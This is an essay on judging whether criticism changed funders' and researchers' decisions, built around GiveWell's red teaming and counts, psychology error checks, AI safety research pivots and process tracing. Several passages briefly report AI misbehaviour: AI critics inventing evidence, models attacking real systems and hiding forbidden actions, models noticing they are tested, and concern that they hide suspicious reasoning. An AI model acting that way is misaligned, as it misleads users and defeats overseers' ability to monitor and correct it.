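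The water estimate fell by more than GiveWell had expected, but GiveWell attributed the drop mainly to new surveys, which suggested that fewer people were using the programme's chlorine dispensers. The charity Evidence Action puts these dispensers beside village water sources, and GiveWell had recommended about $65 million for the programme in January 2022. According to GiveWell's *Lookback*, the estimate for that grant had dropped from 7 to 5 times cash by September 2025. GiveWell also listed the changes it had made to the model since 2022, which roughly cancelled out, and did not credit any of them to the contest. The winners had proposed a formal statistical method to replace GiveWell's cap on how many deaths chlorine could plausibly prevent. In 2025 GiveWell still used the cap, and had raised it. The winning entry may have influenced some of the listed changes, but the list does not show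 that GiveWell ever made the 5 to 10% change it had expected.

GiveWell then stopped funding the programme in Malawi and Uganda. An independent survey had found about 2 million users instead of 5 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*. After the resulting cuts, Evidence Action kept 55% of its dispensers in Uganda, according to its *Following the Evidence Even When It’s Hard*. The survey is enough to explain GiveWell's decision, but someone who knew only that a prize-winning critique had made the programme look less cost-effective in 2022, and that the money stopped a few years later, might credit the critique. Staff explained in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that most of the error probably arose because field workers departed from the written procedure when choosing households or reading the chlorine tests, which outsiders checking a spreadsheet had little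 chance of discovering.

The effects of a less prominent entry can be traced for longer. Yannish Naik and Samantha Field argued that vaccinating some children protects others by more than GiveWell's model allowed, which was simply an extra 20% on the benefit. The critique led to a good deal of research. GiveWell took up the point in a later review of its work and consulted disease modellers. It had thought it might be underestimating the benefits by 40 to 100%, but by December 2025, three years after the critique, its best guess was that protecting others added 10 to 25%, close to the original figure.

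### Red teaming the top charities

In 2023 GiveWell assigned its own staff to criticize the research behind its four top charities, which had received over $1 billion on its recommendation. The charities provide malaria nets, seasonal malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements, and cash incentives for vaccinating infants. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), a red team of about five researchers spent two weeks full time on each charity between August and November. Most had little experience of the programme they examined. Another five to seven people who knew the programmes better answered questions and assessed the red team's arguments.

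Outside experts played a smaller part. Nine of them commented on GiveWell's work, with one to four experts for each charity, and some met the red team. GiveWell admitted that it had little back-and-forth with them. It also disclosed that one expert worked for an organisation that GiveWell had funded for other work, and that another had once advised the vitamin A charity.

Some of the experts' comments led to corrections. Two malaria specialists thought GiveWell was too optimistic about how long nets last, and GiveWell revised its figures. Christine Benn, a professor of global health, raised a more fundamental objection, which had less effect. She argued that the possible harms of mass vitamin A campaigns offset their benefits, and that the campaigns should not be a top priority for GiveWell. GiveWell still funds vitamin A. It did not incorporate the unpublished analysis she supplied, partly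 because the analysis was observational and covered only three locations.

The red team reported four mistakes and ten issues that GiveWell had known about but neglected. The most expensive mistake was relying on a single source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, for estimates of how many children die and from what. A United Nations group's estimate of malaria deaths among young children in Chad was about 2.5 times as high as the institute's. GiveWell says its staff noticed this, so criticism from employees probably accounts for most of the money that moved.

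### The forecast and the count

In September 2024 GiveWell forecast that these findings would lead it to make $5 million to $40 million in grants that year that it would not otherwise have made, and to withhold $5 million to $40 million that it would otherwise have given, out of about $325 million in total. For each grant decision that the findings might change, staff estimated the grant's size, the chance of a reversal, and the share of the credit that the red team would deserve. For example, a $20 million grant with a 30% chance of reversal and a 50% credit share would add $3 million to the forecast. GiveWell did not publish the figures for individual grants because it was still making the decisions.

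GiveWell published its count in December 2025 in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*. Red teaming had led to about $37 million in additional grants and prevented about $20 million in grants, or 11% and 6% of the year's total of about $340 million. Both percentages were within the forecast range.

For each decision, GiveWell assigned red teaming a share of the credit and counted only that share of the money in these totals. In its example, deciding against a $10 million grant counted as $7 million if red teaming deserved 70% of the credit. GiveWell did this because it might have made some of the same decisions without the red team, and because it was already working on some of the issues.

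GiveWell recorded its estimates in a separate spreadsheet, but its written account gives enough figures to infer most of the shares.

| Decision | Full amount | Amount counted | Implied credit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made: malaria nets ($25 million) and seasonal medicine ($3 million) in Chad, and a renewal in Cameroon ($5 million) | $33 million | About $34 million | About 100% |
| Made: four small grants linked to more contact with outside experts | About $1 million | Up to $1 million | Unclear |
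| Made: not itemised | Unknown | About $2 million | Unknown |
| **Total added** | | **About $37 million** | |
| Declined: renewal of a nets campaign in Anambra, Nigeria | $20 million | About $14 million | 70% |
| Declined: a grant related to HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer | About $10 million | About $4 million | 40% |
| Declined: not itemised | Unknown | About $2 million | Unknown |
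| **Total removed** | | **About $20 million** | |

The amount counted in the first row slightly exceeds the full amount, probably because of rounding. Elsewhere GiveWell puts the Chad grants at over $29 million, which would bring the total for the three grants to at least $34 million. With either total, GiveWell credited nearly all of the money to red teaming.

Crediting the criticism with the full $28 million in Chad grants seems too generous, because GiveWell wrote only that it "likely" would not have made them otherwise. If there was a 20% chance that it would have, the grants should count for $22.4 million. Staff considering nets for Chad might have compared the two sources of death estimates anyway.

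Still, the case for a high share is good. The UN figures were available before the red team looked at them, but GiveWell had lacked a reason to check them. After incorporating them, it raised its estimate of malaria deaths in Chad by about 70%. GiveWell had already decided to stop funding seasonal malaria medicine there and had funded a transition out of the programme by 2024, so the $3 million grant went against an existing plan.

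Changing the credit shares changes the totals a great deal, but not the verdict on the forecast.

| Assumption | Grants added | Grants removed |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's credit shares | $37 million | $20 million |
| Every share halved | $18.5 million | $10 million |
| Every share cut to a quarter | $9.25 million | $5 million |
| GiveWell's shares, but none for the Chad nets | $12 million | $20 million |

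Every figure in the table falls within the forecast range of $5 million to $40 million. The forecast would still be correct if GiveWell had exaggerated the red team's influence by a factor of four.

The last row also shows how much the count depends on one decision. The nets for Chad make up about two thirds of the money added. They were part of a $96 million grant in December 2024 that also covered the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Zambia and four Nigerian states (Clark, *Against Malaria Foundation*, 2025). If the UN and the Institute had agreed about Chad, the red team would have had a much smaller total for equally good work. GiveWell made 55 grants in 2024 (GiveWell, *August 2025 Updates*, 2025), and the itemised part of the count comes from about nine decisions.

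### Corrections that moved no money

One of the red team's largest corrections did not change any grant. GiveWell had assumed that only 5 to 10% of people would get malaria nets if nobody ran a mass campaign. After examining surveys and talking to experts, it estimated that 23 to 29% of young children in four countries would sleep under nets from other sources. This lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of nets by 20 to 25%. Other corrections had equally little visible effect on funding.

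| Finding | Change in estimated cost-effectiveness | Effect on grants |
|---|---|---|
| More children would have nets without campaigns | 20 to 25% lower | None |
| Vaccination rates may fall after cash incentives end | 10 to 30% lower in new states | GiveWell "somewhat less likely" to support expansion |
| Fewer children than assumed would be vaccinated without the incentives | 8 to 20% higher | None reported |
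| An antibiotic programme prevents some of the same deaths as vitamin A | About 15% lower | None reported |
| Some nets lose insecticide over time | 1 to 10% lower | No substantial change |

If a programme is estimated to be 16 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, reducing that estimate by 25% brings it to 12, which is still above a funding bar of 10. In Cameroon, by contrast, new mortality estimates raised a programme's estimated cost-effectiveness above the bar of 8 that GiveWell applied to it, and GiveWell renewed the grant.

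GiveWell's estimates are also much less precise than a correction of 20% might suggest. When GiveWell reviewed its first grant for vaccination incentives, it concluded that the programme had prevented about 8,000 deaths rather than the predicted 4,000, mostly because costs were lower than expected. In GiveWell's 2026 webinar, Alex Cohen, the researcher who had revised the deworming estimate, concluded that a programme estimated to be 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers is not clearly worse than one estimated at 10 times. Correcting the assumption about nets was worthwhile, but later measurements have changed some of GiveWell's estimates much more.

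The finding that GiveWell talked to outsiders too little led its researchers to spend more time at conferences and on site visits. In 2024 they spent about 140 days at conferences, up from about 40 in 2023, and about 100 days on site visits, up from about 20. At one conference, a comment from another funder led GiveWell to re-examine its assumptions about HPV and drop a grant of about $10 million. At another, staff learned about Uduma, a rural water company, and GiveWell later gave it $480,000.

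Red teaming plausibly led to the extra travel, since it had proposed attending more conferences. But GiveWell's research team has also grown over the past several years, and a larger team can travel more. The link between red teaming and the HPV decision was also indirect, through a decision to travel more and a chance conversation, which may be why GiveWell gave red teaming only about 40% of the credit.

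### How far to trust the count

The top of GiveWell's red-teaming forecast range was eight times the bottom. GiveWell did not say how likely the result was to fall inside the range, so readers can't tell whether landing there was impressive. It was more exact about the water grant, for which it made 13 predictions with dates and percentages. Of these, 54% came true, against an average stated confidence of 65%. The red-teaming forecast could at least have been proved wrong, because it ruled out the possibility that nothing would change.

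The forecast's timing also weakens it as evidence. GiveWell finished the red teaming in November 2023 but did not publish the forecast until September 2024, and its 2024 grantmaking year ended in January 2025. When it published the forecast, it had already made many of the year's decisions and could have known how they turned out. The most important decision, on nets for Chad, did not come until December. But GiveWell had already begun considering its doubts about the mortality data when assessing new grants to the same charity, so the forecasters had a good idea of where the money might move.

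GiveWell had recommended the grants and run the red team, and it also chose the credit shares, after it knew the outcomes and had published its forecast. It may have wanted a large total to make the exercise look worthwhile. But a large total also means that GiveWell would otherwise have misdirected a large amount of money, so it had an incentive to keep the total low as well.

The progress scores are easier to inflate. GiveWell rated its work on each of the 14 issues from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.6. It gave itself a 5 for finding other ways to get people to use effective treatments. In the summary, it supports that score by citing a $1.5 million study of how people use nets and a public call for water chlorination projects. Further down, GiveWell says that both were under way before the red teaming, so anyone who read only the summary would credit the red team with work it had not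 caused. The scores are also a poor guide to how much grant money changed. GiveWell gave itself an 8 for making its models more consistent, which changed no grants, and another 8 for checking mortality data, which accounts for about $48 million of the $57 million in the two totals.

Neither total measures how much good the changes did. Suppose the nets in Chad are worth 12 times cash, and the $25 million would otherwise have gone to a programme worth 10 times cash. Moving the money then does as much extra good as giving that programme another $5 million. If the UN overestimates malaria deaths in Chad, the change may have done harm, but the count would be the same.

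Even so, GiveWell named most of the grants, gave their sizes and explained its reasons, so a reader can change any credit share and recalculate the total.

### AI critics

GiveWell's human red team took about 40 person-weeks, not counting the colleagues who helped, so it could not do the same for every programme. From May to September 2025, GiveWell tried using AI models to criticise its research in six grantmaking areas. According to its *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), staff first had a model summarise the academic literature. They then gave a model that summary and GiveWell's own research, and told it to generate 20 to 30 criticisms, discard any that GiveWell had already addressed, and return the best 15. Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time, mostly spent reading the results.

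Staff found about 15% of the criticisms useful. Most of the others were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or were based on misunderstandings of its work, and some relied on invented evidence. One criticism from a model was that free chlorine might discourage local officials from investing in piped water. GiveWell thought this was plausible, but the focus groups cited as evidence had never taken place.

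In five of the six areas, the models produced about 85 criticisms. GiveWell staff thought 14 were worth investigating, but they had already thought of eight of those, although the documents they gave the models did not mention them. The other six, about 7% of the total, were new. One was that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria that GiveWell attributes to nets. The eight familiar criticisms are still encouraging, because they suggest that a model can find real weaknesses in a programme that nobody has yet studied closely.

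If 15% of the AI criticisms are useful, a report with 15 criticisms contains about two useful ones, and finding each takes roughly half an hour of staff time. The human red team spent over 100 hours on each of its 14 issues. But one of those issues moved tens of millions of dollars, while GiveWell did not expect the AI criticisms to cause any major changes to its grants. Researchers often judged the usefulness of criticisms of their own work, and they may have dismissed some good points as misunderstandings.

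The 15% figure also applies to models from 2025. By that December, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of the criticisms were relevant, and in June 2026 Cohen said that the models had become much better at spotting potential flaws. As criticism becomes easier to produce, the number of criticisms a funder receives will be an even weaker sign of whether its grants have changed.

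## Abandoned projects, new research directions and changed hiring

GiveWell could count the grants that criticism changed because each grant was a separate decision with a known dollar amount. Research groups seldom make decisions that are so easy to count. When criticism persuades a group to do different research, outsiders may see a project end, a new topic appear in its papers, or an unfamiliar job title on its website. Each of these also happens for reasons unrelated to criticism, and often becomes visible long after the decision behind it.

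### Dating the decision

Criticism cannot have caused a decision that came before it, so an observer needs to know roughly when the group decided, which is usually before the decision became public.

| What an outsider sees | How to date the decision | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| A group announces that it has closed a project | The announcement gives the latest possible date. The group's last request for money or staff for the project suggests an earliest one | Funding ran out, the lead researcher left, or the group finished the work |
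| A line of work stops without announcement | Some time between the last paper or code change and the first list of current projects that omits it | A secrecy policy, a slow journal, a researcher on leave |
| A team takes a new name | Compare saved copies of its web page | A merger, a new manager, a fundraising campaign |
| A group publishes on different topics | Take the date of the first paper on the new topic and subtract the months the research took | A new technical result, better tools, a new co-author |
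| A group advertises a new kind of job | The posting date, or the earlier date of the budget that pays for the job | Growth, a departure, a new legal duty |

A line of work that stops without announcement takes the longest to recognise. A group that publishes an average of three papers a year on a topic, at random times, has a 22% chance of publishing none in a given six months and a 5% chance of publishing none in a given year, even if its effort hasn't changed. An observer therefore has to wait about a year before a gap is much evidence that the work has stopped, and by then several critics may have published something. Papers already at a journal can also keep appearing after the work has stopped.

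Renaming a team costs almost nothing, so the useful check is whether the same people go on writing the same kind of paper.

### Five critics and one manuscript

One of the clearest cases of paid critics halting a piece of research comes from psychology. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes an experiment unrelated to the effective altruism training programme of the same name. The psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors had completed a study and volunteered the manuscript, which they were ready to submit to a journal. The organisers randomly selected five critics from 22 volunteers, covering areas such as statistics, study design and the psychology of emotion. They paid each critic $200 and gave them three weeks with the study's materials, data and code.

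The critics filed 107 reports. Ruben Arslan, the neutral arbiter, read the authors' responses and concluded that the reports contained 18 distinct critical issues, five of them major. The organisers donated to GiveWell for each issue: $100 for a major error, $20 for a minor problem in reproducing the computations, and $10 for something easy to fix. The donations came to $660. With the critics' fees, the exercise cost $1,660, or about $330 per major error, not counting the authors' and arbiter's time.

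Two of the major errors were unknown limitations of the study's key manipulation (what the experimenters varied between participants). The others were a poor power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a misreported statistical test and missing information about the sample. Rewriting can fix a misreported test but not an experiment that varied the wrong thing. Coles and his co-authors held back the manuscript and began a new study to address some of the problems.

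This is strong evidence that the criticism had an effect. The authors had been about to submit, so we know what they would otherwise have done. Within weeks they changed that plan, and the new study addressed faults that the critics had found. But Coles had volunteered his own work for criticism, so he was probably more willing than most researchers to act on it. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that such a review can be done.

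Without the organisers' account, an outsider would have seen only a paper that came out late or not at all. The criticism also led to more research on the topic, so a count of abandoned projects would have missed its effect.

Lakens and Tiokhin thought the same criticism would have substantially improved the study if it had come before the researchers ran it. A larger project, Many Labs 5, did use expert criticism at that stage. According to the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications*, the project's teams repeated 10 psychology experiments after the original researchers had expressed reservations about earlier attempts to replicate them. The teams revised their designs to follow expert advice, then kept revising until a journal editor accepted them. They also used far more participants. Comparing the old and new designs shows that reviewers changed the methods, but the original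 findings proved no easier to replicate.

### Error checks on published papers

The ERROR programme pays experts to check influential published papers, mostly in psychology. Malte Elson of the University of Bern and his colleagues launched it in February 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs for four years. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), a reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus that rises with the seriousness of the errors, to a maximum of 2,500 francs. Authors earn 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none, which gives them a small reason to play down their mistakes.

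ERROR's procedure produces a better record than most exchanges between critics and researchers. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the reviewer writes a report, a supervisor evaluates it, and the authors can defend themselves. ERROR then recommends a response, from a minor correction to a retraction. The published report includes any reply the authors choose to give, so readers can distinguish what the critic found from what the authors accepted.

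The first review, in May 2024, covered a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel on how to design experiments about inhibiting an action. Wessel had reviewed earlier studies, and Russell Poldrack of Stanford University checked 10% of them. Wessel and Poldrack describe the outcome in *Bounty hunting for blunders* (The Transmitter, 2024). Poldrack found a coding mistake in one figure, some overlooked studies and some wrongly copied numbers, none of which affected the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study in the review. They found more mistakes but also introduced some new ones. The journal's editor decided that the errors did not warrant a correction.

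Wessel's laboratory now has two people check every number copied from a paper, and he used the ERROR review to persuade his staff of the value of checking one another's code. These changes in the laboratory's methods do not appear in the journal, where the criticism seems to have changed nothing. The Transmitter does not date the double-checking, however, and Wessel may have introduced some of it earlier. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, one of the programme's goals is to weigh the benefits of paying for error detection against its costs. A calculation that included only published corrections would leave out benefits of this kind.

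A later review found a more serious problem in a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues, which linked disproportionate use of lethal force by police to racial biases in the surrounding region. ERROR (2025) announced in January that the reviewer, Will Lowe, had found a major error affecting a core conclusion, and recommended that the authors seek a correction. Hehman publicised the finding himself, which is good evidence that he took the criticism seriously. A correction notice from the journal would be better evidence that the published record had changed.

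That was the only major error found by the four reviews that ERROR had completed by July 2025, as Elson reported in *The ERROR project* (2025). One in four is a poor guide to how often psychology papers contain major errors, because the sample is tiny and includes only papers whose authors consented to a review. By August 2024, ERROR had obtained consent for only 17 of the 134 papers it had selected. Researchers who agree are probably more confident in their data, or more willing to admit mistakes, than those who ignore the request. The same problem affects any attempt to learn from volunteers how researchers in general respond to criticism.

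### Changes of direction without a commissioned critic

AI safety groups also drop major lines of work for reasons other than criticism. In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. It still reported "steady progress" in December 2019. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying the project had "largely failed". He thought the work was going too slowly for the time left before AGI, and did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or explored new ideas.

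MIRI had not run out of money. It skipped its formal winter fundraiser partly because donors had already given so much, and it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, above its original estimate. The sceptical reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2016 probably don't explain the failure, because they examined the older Agent Foundations agenda, and MIRI continued work related to that agenda after 2020.

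Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction because of its own results. It had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people might be able to interpret. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving them lower priority, after a simpler method did better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. That December, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues described a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Over the previous year they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to safety problems they could try to solve directly, using experiments to measure their progress. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested.

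Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. The team had moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes relying on their written reasoning less safe. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why.

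METR had raised a related worry when it asked Anthropic whether training might teach models to hide suspicious reasoning, so solicited criticism could have contributed. But Lindsey supports the point with tests of the newest models. The announcement also describes a change that happened "over the past year", so METR's autumn 2026 reviews came too late to have started it.

### Measuring direction from text

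In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for work on particular topics. Myers found that persuading a scientist to move even slightly from an existing line of work took substantial funding. Biomedical laboratories may find it harder to switch than AI researchers, who often need only different code. Still, if a group makes a large change after reading a critique and receives no new money for it, the critique is a more plausible cause than if a grant had arrived at the same time.

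Researchers can judge how large a change is by comparing a group's new papers with its old ones. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) counts how often each journal appears in the references of a scientist's new paper and in the references of everything the scientist published in an earlier five-year period. The "pivot size" is the cosine distance between the two sets of counts, which is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the sets have no journals in common.

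In a simplified, invented example, 60% of a researcher's earlier references are to machine learning journals, 30% to mathematics and 10% to psychology. In a new paper, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Multiplying the matching shares and adding the results gives 0.31. Squaring the shares in each list, adding them and taking the square root gives 0.678 for the earlier references and 0.583 for the new paper. The distance is therefore 1 − 0.31/(0.678 × 0.583), or about 0.22.

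Other measures use topics or words. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares the topic shares of papers by the 3,000 leading authors in each subfield of AI from one period to the next. Someone has to define the topics, and the method may treat a move to a neighbouring topic like a move to a distant one. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) addresses this by measuring the distance between specialties from the wording of about 10 million abstracts, so a move from biology to genetics counts as small and one from physics to history as large.

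Researchers also change topics without being criticized. According to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), the average pivot size of advanced authors rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while that of junior authors hardly changed. If a group of senior researchers was criticized in 2022 and its pivot size rose by 0.03 over the next three years, that increase would be no larger than the average for its peers. The study of geopolitical tensions accounted for such changes by matching 6,926 affected scientists with 13,685 others who had similar careers, fields and habits of switching topics. AI safety has too few research groups for matching on that scale.

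Distance also depends on which papers the observer compares. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) maps each transport researcher's work by topic and follows it through five-year periods. It records both the total distance travelled and the distance between the first and last positions. A researcher who moves three units away and then returns has travelled six units, but the distance between the first and last positions is zero. If a critique prompted a two-year experiment that failed, only the total distance would show it.

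None of these measures shows whether a group moved towards what its critic recommended. An observer could check this by measuring how close the group's papers were to the recommended topic before and after the critique.

Measures based on published text can fail completely when a group keeps its work private. MIRI did not publish most of its 2017 programme, its largest focus for several years, and warned that its public work was unrepresentative. Its papers and posts from 2020 were largely about other subjects, including new mathematical models of agents. Someone tracking MIRI's direction through its publications would very likely have missed both the start and the end of its main project.

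### Job advertisements

A job advertisement can reveal a group's plans before the group has published any papers on them. Economists use large collections of online vacancies to study what firms are doing, because each advertisement has a date, an employer and a list of required skills. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues used US vacancies from 2010 onwards to detect firms adopting AI. They identified workplaces with many tasks that AI could do, then tracked how often those workplaces asked for AI skills. These workplaces drove the growth in AI vacancies up to 2018. As these workplaces adopted AI, they also hired less for other jobs and changed the skills they required for the remaining jobs.

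Job advertisements also respond to the labour market. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found in 2018 that US employers had raised their requirements more in cities that the Great Recession had hit harder. If an AI safety group starts asking for more experience, it may be responding to a rise in the number of experienced people looking for work rather than to criticism.

The economists could average over millions of vacancies, but a small research group may advertise only four jobs in a year, so one unusual post would make up a quarter of the total. An observer therefore has to read the individual advertisements and find out who took the jobs, since plans and hires can differ. At the end of 2017, for example, MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers in two years. Two years later it had added eight, with a ninth due to start. Open Philanthropy had more than doubled its yearly support for MIRI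 in 2017, so money is an obvious explanation for much of the growth.

No AI safety organisation is known to have publicly tied a change in its hiring to criticism it had asked for. Outside AI, GiveWell credited red teaming with getting its staff to spend more time with outside experts, but that changed how staff work rather than whom GiveWell hires. The closest case in AI safety is Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016, based partly on commissioned reviews, not to give MIRI a larger grant. The larger grant would have paid for new researchers, but job advertisements can't show this effect because the positions were never created.

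A convincing record would start with a hiring plan dated before the critique, listing the posts and the budget. Suppose a group plans to hire two theorists, and a paid reviewer points out that nobody on the staff can judge whether its experiments are large enough. The budget manager then writes a dated note that cites this comment and changes one of the posts to a statistician's. The advertisement and the hire would show that the group carried out the decision, and the statistician's work a year later would show whether the research also changed. The fixed number of posts matters because the group has to give up a theorist to get the statistician. If it had hired both theorists and added a statistician with money from a new grant, it might have done so without the critique.

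## Would the change have happened anyway

A funder or research group that does exactly what a critic recommended may have been about to do it anyway. The effect of the criticism is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the criticism. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, but an evaluator can list the other possible causes of a change and look for evidence that would be surprising if one of them were the true cause.

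### Four rival explanations

A group may have changed course because of new evidence that reached the whole field at about the same time. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both turned to more practical safety work within about a year of each other, and neither is known to have done so because of a commissioned critic. If a critic had recommended the move to one of them a month beforehand, the advice would have looked far more influential than it was. Observers can check for this by looking at whether similar groups that nobody criticised made the same change.

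Alternatively, the organisation may have already known about the problem. GiveWell's red team reported 14 problems, ten of which GiveWell had known about but neglected. A critic can still have an effect by making a known problem harder to ignore, but a new manager or a deadline might have done the same. Task lists and meeting notes from before the criticism can show what the staff knew.

Insiders' doubts can also lead to the criticism. A director who has lost faith in a programme is more likely to commission a review of it, and may choose a reviewer with a record of scepticism. The director's doubts cause both the critical review and the cut, so reviews and cuts would occur together even if nobody read the reviews. It helps to know who proposed the critic and what the critic had already published. Choosing critics by lottery, as the organisers of the psychology red team did, removes only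 part of the problem, because somebody still chooses which work to review.

Finally, the criticism may have had only a symbolic use, to justify a decision already made. Even if no early draft of the decision survives, a grantee may be able to show that they were told of an unfavorable decision before the critique came.

Several of these can be true of the same decision. A director might have doubts, see them confirmed by new data, and then commission a critique that settles the matter.

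### Process tracing

Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to explain a single war or law. One of their methods, process tracing, uses detailed evidence from inside a case to choose between explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, building on work by Stephen Van Evera in 1997 and Andrew Bennett in 2010. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. The table applies them to the claim that criticism caused a funder's decision.

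| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Rivals become slightly less likely | The claim becomes slightly less likely | GiveWell stopped funding chlorine dispensers in two countries a few years after a prize-winning critique had made them look less cost-effective (pass) |
| Hoop | Rivals become somewhat less likely | The claim is ruled out | Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute before launching its AI contest, so the contest did not cause those grants (fail) |
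| Smoking gun | Rivals become much less likely | The claim survives | GiveWell had paid to wind down its support for malaria medicine in Chad, then funded the programme again and credited its red team (pass) |
| Doubly decisive | Rivals are ruled out | The claim is ruled out | Invented: a committee votes on a grant, reads a critique and nothing else, and votes again an hour later |

Collier notes that in social science a single test can rarely both support one explanation and eliminate the others, but several weaker tests together can.

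The same fact can also serve as a different test, depending on what the observer assumes. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which one murder suspect seems too timid for such a savage attack. If timid people never commit such murders, the suspect fails a hoop test and is innocent. If they seldom do, his timidity is only straw-in-the-wind evidence of innocence. Similarly, suppose a funder moves money a week after receiving a critique. If its budget process always takes six months, the critique cannot have caused the move. If the director can move money overnight, the timing slightly supports the claim that it did.

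A campaign for free health care in Ghana published a report that criticised the country's health insurance scheme and put its coverage at 18% of the population in 2009. The head of the insurance authority called the report malicious and said the true figure was 62%, according to MyJoyOnline's *NHIA Oxfam report is misleading and mischievous*. The authority later changed how it counted active members. At an international meeting in Geneva, Ghana's delegation said that the report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015), a guide for evaluators from the Centre for Development Impact, treats this remark as a smoking gun because the authority had at first dismissed the report. It adds that evidence linking a policy change so clearly to one campaign is unusual.

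The main rival explanation is that the authority was revising its method anyway. A delegation might still have thanked the campaigners in that case, because a government that corrects itself after criticism makes a good impression abroad. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend treating the fact that a statement was made as the evidence, and asking how likely the speakers were to make it under each explanation. Here, that depends on what the delegation stood to gain in each case.

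Fairfield and Charman think the four named tests are unnecessary, because evidence varies in strength by degree and the likelihood ratio already measures that strength. They point to a textbook example of a smoking gun with a ratio of only 4, which they consider noticeable but not decisive. They suggest a ratio of about 1,000 for decisive evidence.

They also warn against comparing an explanation only with the claim that it is false, since a critique can fail to matter in many ways. In their example, Chile abolished a tax subsidy in 2005 that mainly benefited the rich. Fairfield attributed this to the president's public challenge to the right-wing opposition to act on its campaign talk about inequality. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before but had always given up because the right would resist.

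One rival explanation was that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus. Fairfield and Charman judged the testimony about 1,000 times as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under this one, because the institutions had been the same during the failed attempts. They judged the same testimony only about twice as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under another rival, that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

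### An invented case with numbers

In this invented example, a critic advises a funder to move $5 million a year from conferences to repeating important safety experiments, and to give the money only to teams with no ties to the original researchers. The funder does so four months later. An observer wants to know whether the critique was decisive, meaning that without it the funder would not have made the change when it did. Before looking at the details, the observer puts the chance at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7.

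| Clue | Probability if the critique was decisive | Probability if it was not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it was decisive, after this clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change matches the critique's specific content, including the rule about ties | 60% | 15% | 4 | 63% |
| The change came within four months | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 72% |
| A similar funder made the same change without the critique | 15% | 50% | 0.3 | 44% |
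| An internal note names the critique as a reason | 50% | 10% | 5 | 79% |

The four ratios multiply to 9, which raises the odds from 3:7 to 27:7, or a chance of about 79%. Without the note, the ratios multiply to 1.8 and the chance is about 44%. The order of the clues doesn't affect the result.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. A sceptic who started at 10% would finish at 50%, and an optimist who started at 50% would finish at 90%. The combined ratio for all four clues is also far below the 1,000 that Fairfield and Charman would call decisive. They caution that such numbers are somewhat arbitrary and can seem more precise than they are, but two people who disagree can use them to find out whether they started from different estimates or interpreted a particular clue differently.

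Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the critique was decisive, learning one clue would not change the probability of another. This assumption often fails. A funder that wants to justify an existing decision will look for a critique that recommends the same thing. A match between the critique and the decision therefore makes a note citing the critique more likely, even if the critique had no effect. If that reduces the note's ratio from 5 to 2, the final probability falls from 79% to 61%.

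Fairfield and Charman's solution is to judge each clue in light of those already counted, or to combine closely related clues. In the Chilean case, a former president and a finance ministry official both credited the president's challenge. Fairfield and Charman treated the two interviews as one piece of evidence because the interviewees had probably discussed the reform and formed a shared account of it.

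The similar funder's action is a clue against the critic's influence only if that funder acted independently of the critique. If its staff had read a published copy, the critic may have influenced both organisations. An observer who drops the clue for this reason would put the chance at 93%.

The note's ratio of 5 also doesn't show how much the rival explanations differ in their chance of producing such a note. The next table takes the 70% chance that the critique was not decisive and splits it among those explanations. It also gives each one an invented probability of producing such a note. Weighted by the starting chances, these probabilities average 10%.

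| Rival explanation | Starting chance | Probability of the note | Ratio in favour of the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence reached everyone | 20% | 2% | 25 |
| The funder already knew of the problem | 20% | 3% | 17 |
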